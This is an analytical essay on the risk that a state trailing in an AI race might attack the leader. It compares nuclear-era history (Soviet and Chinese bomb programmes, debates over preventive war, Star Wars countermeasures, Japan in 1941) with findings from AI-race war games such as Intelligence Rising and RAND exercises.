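While he trailed the United States in atomic weapons, Stalin relied on his army. He had cut it from more than 11 million people to fewer than 3 million by 1948, but American planners still expected it to overrun much of western Europe if war came. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or do much to stop its army from advancing. Holloway argues that Stalin also took care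 not to look frightened. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, although he still had no bomb.

Moscow also negotiated. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss inspection.

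Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its lead before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Chinese complaints about a pause in AI development that leaves the United States ahead closely resemble the Soviet position. Holloway doubts that a different American offer would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb, and Soviet work continued throughout the talks.

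American intelligence overestimated how long the nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible Soviet test in mid-1950 and the most probable date in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, 14 months after the CIA had estimated that a test was most likely five years away. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, a new CIA memorandum gave the same two dates. Groves had said it could take up to 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior scientific advisers, came much closer in 1944, when they thought a capable rival could catch up in three or four years.

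These mistakes probably made war less likely, because a government that thinks it has years left feels little pressure to attack. A Chinese government that made the opposite mistake, and thought an American breakthrough was months away when it was years away, might attack needlessly.

### When the leader considered attacking

Some Americans wanted to attack while they had the advantage. Early in 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's bomb sites in a week.

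Officials considered the idea more quietly and rejected it. NSC-68, the policy paper that set out American strategy in April 1950, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It also argued that bombing would probably not force Moscow to surrender or keep the Soviet army from taking much of Europe and Asia. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately asked whether duty to future generations might one day require starting a war at the best moment. The following year he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

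Ten years later Washington had the same debate about China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (International Security, winter 2000–01) reconstructs it from declassified papers. In April 1963 the military chiefs listed options ranging from sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan to a blockade and air attacks. In July President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

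Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the military balance. He thought an attack on China's nuclear facilities would delay the program by four or five years at best, and that the United States might not know where all of them were. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They were still willing to consider a joint operation with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. The president was also seven weeks from an election and was presenting himself as the cautious candidate. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

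Robert Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence. In August American analysts recognised the test site in satellite photographs, but they did not expect a test before the end of the year, because they thought the bomb would use plutonium and China did not have enough. The Chinese used uranium from a plant that the analysts did not think was ready, so bombing the reactor that worried Washington most would not have stopped the test.

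Moral objections and public opinion mattered in both debates, but practical doubts may have mattered more. The United States expected to lose western Europe if it attacked the Soviet Union. It expected an attack on China to gain it a few years at most, and the threat did not seem bad enough to justify a war. These doubts would restrain a state less if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Leaders have also attacked when they expected little retaliation, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

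### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it an attempt to disarm his country.

Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), used the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet defence official, to trace the Soviet response to the American missile defence programme. The Soviet Union at first tried to match it. In 1985 its leaders approved a large set of missile defence and space weapon projects, many of which the arms industry had already wanted, but most of the expensive ones came to little. Soviet scientists argued that defeating the American system would be cheaper than copying it. Decoys could confuse its sensors, missiles with a shorter burn would give space weapons less time to hit them, and other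 weapons could attack its satellites.

Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said in 1985 that adding to the missile shield had to cost less than overcoming the addition. This test shows why countermeasures were attractive. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 million and has an even chance of hitting its target, and a convincing decoy costs $1 million. The defender then spends $20 million on average to destroy each decoy, so even an attacker with a much smaller economy can add decoys faster than the defender can afford to destroy them.

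This is the best historical support for Fearon's view that a trailing state can protect its deterrent without matching the leader. But the SDI programme was public and slow, and it never produced a working shield, so nobody tested the countermeasures against one. SDI also prevented a bargain at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not confine SDI research to the laboratory. Gorbachev kept a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI until the following February, by which time Soviet scientists were less worried about the shield.

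### Japan in 1941

Japan did attack a stronger rival, and Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses it as his example of desperation. The Japanese navy had long believed that it needed at least 70 percent of the American fleet's strength to defend the western Pacific. In 1940 Congress approved a huge building programme, and Japanese planners could work out what would follow:

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American fleet |
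|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

By one rule of thumb, a fleet's fighting power grows with the square of its size. On that rule, Japan's would have fallen from about half of America's to less than a tenth in three years.

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' wartime supply. It could withdraw from its conquests in China, as Washington wanted, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight. The embargo made a commitment problem worse, because Japan's leaders expected harsher demands once their fuel was gone.

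In the summer of 1941, a government institute in Tokyo had young officials and officers act as a mock cabinet and play through a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would lose a long war. Hideki Tojo, then the army minister, dismissed this as a desk exercise and said real wars do not go according to plan. The attack on Pearl Harbor that December sank or damaged eight American battleships, but six returned to service, and the aircraft carriers were not in port and escaped damage.

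Like the oil embargo on Japan, chip controls make a trailing state's position worse the longer it waits. But Japan's fleet could not sail without oil, while China's armed forces and economy can run without the best AI chips, and China is building its own. China also has nuclear weapons to protect it if it waits, which Japan did not. Japan's case shows that a government may attack even when it expects to lose, if the alternative looks like a slow and certain defeat.

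### How far these cases apply to AI

Two decisions not to attack are very weak evidence. A leading state with a 50 percent chance of attacking each time would still hold back twice in a row a quarter of the time. In both cases, the state that considered attacking was also ahead. Japan is the only one of these states that attacked while trailing, and it targeted a fleet rather than a research programme.

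Nuclear programmes were easier to watch than AI. Analysts could photograph reactors and test sites from above, and in September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific picked up dust from the first Soviet test. Even so, analysts misjudged the date of that test by almost four years and were wrong about what the Chinese bomb was made of. Outsiders have less to photograph at an AI laboratory, and finishing a model releases no debris for them to detect.

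Nobody can calculate the military effect of superintelligence the way American officers could calculate that of the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do, and American officers could count their bombs and work out that those bombs would not defeat the Soviet army.

The American lead did not compound either. An atomic bomb cannot design a better one, and the Soviet Union became much safer once it had even a few of its own. The Soviet case is therefore a good guide only if AI leads tend to fade rather than grow.

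### Games about the AI race

Because there are so few historical cases, researchers also have people play out AI races in simulation games. The game with the longest record is Intelligence Rising, which began in Oxford and Cambridge. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

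Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers, and it can keep some of this secret. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", roughly the same as AGI, and another roll determines whether each team's system is safe.

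Most games had 8 to 12 players. They included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked on AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report how often things happened in words:

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Stole model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events |
| Attacked the leader to stop it finishing, when running second | "Quite a few" games |
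| Invaded Taiwan, as China, mainly for its chip plants | About a third of the most recent games |
| Agreed to slow down or to build the AI together | Few games, and defections were common |
| Used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Delayed launching their own AI because of safety concerns | Never |

Attacks usually came near the end, when the side in second place learned that its rival was about to finish. The attackers were sometimes American and sometimes Chinese. Many started with a cyberattack that would stop the leader's project or, if the project succeeded, let them steal the result. Teams playing a trailing state often treated sabotage and theft as one operation, although analysts usually discuss them separately.

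Players gave two reasons for attacking. Some feared that the winner would impose its values on everyone permanently, and in several games the race ended badly because of this fear, even though the leader had done its safety work well. Others, more often on the Chinese side, attacked because two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. A leader could address the second concern by being more careful, but that would not address the first.

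Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that good outcomes often require an agreement, made before anyone wins, that democratic and non-democratic governments will both keep their autonomy. They say they do not know how to make a winner keep it. Talks that began in the last turns of a game usually failed, and hurried agreements often broke down into cyberattacks or fighting within minutes. They also noticed that building up armed forces alarmed rivals less than building up cyber weapons, possibly because teams could see the armed forces but not the cyber weapons. This gives some support to Kreps's hopes for openness.

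Stealing the leader's model did not usually win a team the race. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and the game went badly if any of their systems was unsafe. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three. A trailing state that steals the leader's model is more likely to finish, but it also adds another system that could cause a disaster.

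RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, which includes the $200 billion Chinese programme, covers only the leader's side. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and staff present possible courses of action. Predd and colleagues report that participants had trouble judging whether China's 12-month timetable and the American company's announcement were credible. Many wanted to invest more, relax energy rules and give laboratories access to secret government data. Some favoured an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Girven, writing about the same six runs, notes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and political uncertainty. The summary of the exercise does not give the number of people who favoured each course.

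RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed to find out under what conditions competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. The game also examines how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks that players take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. The formal models depend most on the answers to these questions and have the least evidence for them. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater does not yet show how often a trailing state would choose to attack. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) covers an earlier game, which explores more generally how AGI might change relations between states.

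### Why players may not behave like governments

In some war games, the designers decide in advance that a state will attack. RAND's Societal Warfare games, part of the series that Predd and colleagues describe, have China spread propaganda about AI in the United States and then attack AI infrastructure. Players in the seven runs found it hard to work out quickly who was responsible, and the games may help Americans prepare a response. But they are not evidence that China would attack, since the script required it.

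Intelligence Rising gives players more freedom, but its design still influences their choices. The rules make companies race ahead unless governments act early, so governments unsurprisingly usually fell behind. Military and cyber power count towards victory, which rewards teams for building them up. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator sometimes asked each one in secret whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given them the idea.

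The most misleading rule may be that the game ends. No team ever delayed its launch for safety, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. A team on its last turn has no later turns to save for, and if it causes a disaster, the facilitator just reads a bad story aloud. A real government would have to live with the results of an attack or an unsafe launch. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, cheating also becomes more tempting as fewer rounds remain.

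The players are not representative of the governments they play. Of the 43 games, 21 were held in Britain and seven in the United States, and none is listed as held in China. Players heard about the game mostly by word of mouth, through groups already interested in AI risk. They usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this reflects how mostly Western players imagine Beijing. CNAS wants Washington to hold an exercise on how to stop China from reaching AGI. That exercise would have the same weakness unless people who know Chinese decision-making well played the Chinese side.

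The record of Intelligence Rising relies on the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. "Quite a few" games could mean eight or 20. RAND's six runs are too few to rule much out, because an outcome with a 39 percent chance of happening in each run would be absent from all six about 5 percent of the time.

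War games with human players usually have few runs, and designers cannot control differences in players' backgrounds. Players also have a strong bias towards action, because they have given up a day to play and doing nothing is dull. President Johnson's advisers in 1964, by contrast, could decide to let China test its bomb and go on to other business. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a war game in which AI systems play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. AI systems can play far more often than people can, which would help with the small number of runs, but as the article's title implies, nobody knows what makes them escalate.

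Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that a game built to simulate combat should not also be used to test deterrence or escalation, because political questions require different information from military ones. For example, a game can show how a blockade might affect chip supplies, but not whether Beijing would order one.

Players in Intelligence Rising attacked far more readily than the American governments that considered attacking the Soviet Union and China. Part of the difference must come from the games' lack of real stakes and bias towards action. But the players also knew from the rules, as no president did, that whoever finished first could win everything. If a real government became equally sure of that, the games might predict its behaviour better than the history does.
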